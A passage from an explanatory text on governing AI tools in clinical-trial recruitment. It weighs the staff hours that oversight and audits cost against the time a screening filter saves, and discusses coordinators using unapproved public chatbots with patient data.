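The results should change how much the tool may do. In *ClinGuard*, an automated circuit breaker adjusts the system's autonomy according to routine data on its performance. A recruitment site could do this by hand, for example by returning a filter to pilot conditions when reviewers catch fewer than an agreed share of seeded errors. This makes sense even if the tool has not become worse, because its use was justified by reviewers' ability to catch its errors.

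### When checking consumes the saving

All this takes staff time, which the tool was supposed to save. Qian's LECRA framework treats recruitment as a system of people and software in which arranging, verifying and monitoring the work all have costs. Qian expects sharing work between people and software to do best when reviewers can verify an answer without redoing the software's work. The gain shrinks or reverses when cases are ambiguous or when poor alerts wear reviewers out. Scaling up helps only while governance costs stay low enough relative to the benefits.

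LECRA is untested and contains no cost estimates, but a simple calculation shows how the saving can disappear. If staff need $t$ hours per chart, the hours saved are

$$S = t(N - L - A) - F$$

where $N$ is the number of patients, $L$ the number the filter lists for review, $A$ the number of discarded charts in the audit, and $F$ the fixed hours for preparing and governing the tool.

Suppose each chart takes 20 minutes to read and the audit covers 300 discarded charts. To create the reference answers, two people each read 200 past charts, which together takes 133 hours. Training, vendor checks and paperwork take another 80 hours.

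| Staff hours | Anna's clinic (1,000 patients) | Hospital group (10,000 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every chart without the tool | 333 | 3,333 |
| Reviewing listed patients | 20 | 441 |
| Auditing 300 discarded charts | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed work | 213 | 213 |
| Hours saved | 0 | 2,579 |

Oversight at Anna's clinic takes as much time as the filter saves. The staff would do better to read all 1,000 charts, because they would spend the same time and probably miss fewer patients. The clinic could shorten the audit, but it would then know less about which patients the filter misses.

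The hospital group's saving is partly theoretical because its staff would never have read every chart, so the number of patients found in the same time is a fairer comparison. With the filter and all its oversight, staff find the 346 eligible patients of the earlier example in about 755 hours. If they spent those hours reading charts at random, they would find about 86. At that scale, even oversight that takes many hours is worthwhile.

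A site can also spread only some of the fixed costs over many trials. Training and vendor checks carry over to the next trial, but most new eligibility criteria need new tests.

Parikh's reviewers saved no time when the software assisted their reading, so any hours spent on governance would have added to the total work. A site would have to justify those hours by the modest gain in accuracy.

Wójcik and colleagues point out that most trial agreements and site budgets include no money for local validation, extra checking or monitoring. They expect sites probably won't do this work unless someone funds it and a named person is responsible for it. Small sites may need the sponsor to supply validation evidence and training, and should avoid high-impact tools if they don't get that support.

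Reducing the burden of review can also make it less effective. Qian lists override rates and reviewer time among the measures of oversight burden, and a manager could lower both by encouraging staff to agree with the tool quickly. Low override rates and short review times would then look efficient, even though they can suggest that oversight is only nominal.

### The chatbot that nobody approved

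None of these controls applies when a coordinator pastes part of a patient's record into a public chatbot. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that this may currently be the most common failure, though they give no figures. The site doesn't know which model produced the answer, so it can't validate the system, and the sponsor and its monitors don't see any of this. If the text identifies a patient, the coordinator may also have broken data protection law.

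In their example, a coordinator asks a public chatbot to summarise a long document before she completes a screening note. The summary is plausible but leaves out an exclusion criterion. The sponsor later notices a mismatch, but the site cannot find out what she entered, whether it identified the patient or whether the summary affected the screening log. The same thing could happen if she pasted in the letter about Paul's heart attack and the summary omitted the date. An audit of the site's approved software would not find the error, because that software would have played no part in it.

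CT:IQ recommends written directions on how staff may and may not use AI. Wójcik and colleagues think such directions should specify which systems, users, tasks and types of data are permitted, but they do not expect a policy alone to be enough. They also recommend technical blocks or warnings where the law allows, training with concrete examples, and an easy way to report an accidental disclosure.

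Their most practical suggestion is to give staff an approved tool for tasks they would otherwise do with a public chatbot, such as summarising or translating a document. The tool has to be convenient, because a coordinator with 40 charts to finish that afternoon will be tempted to use a public chatbot if the approved tool requires three forms and a two-day wait. For low-impact tasks, lighter oversight of the approved tool may therefore be safer than strict rules that lead staff to use a public chatbot instead.
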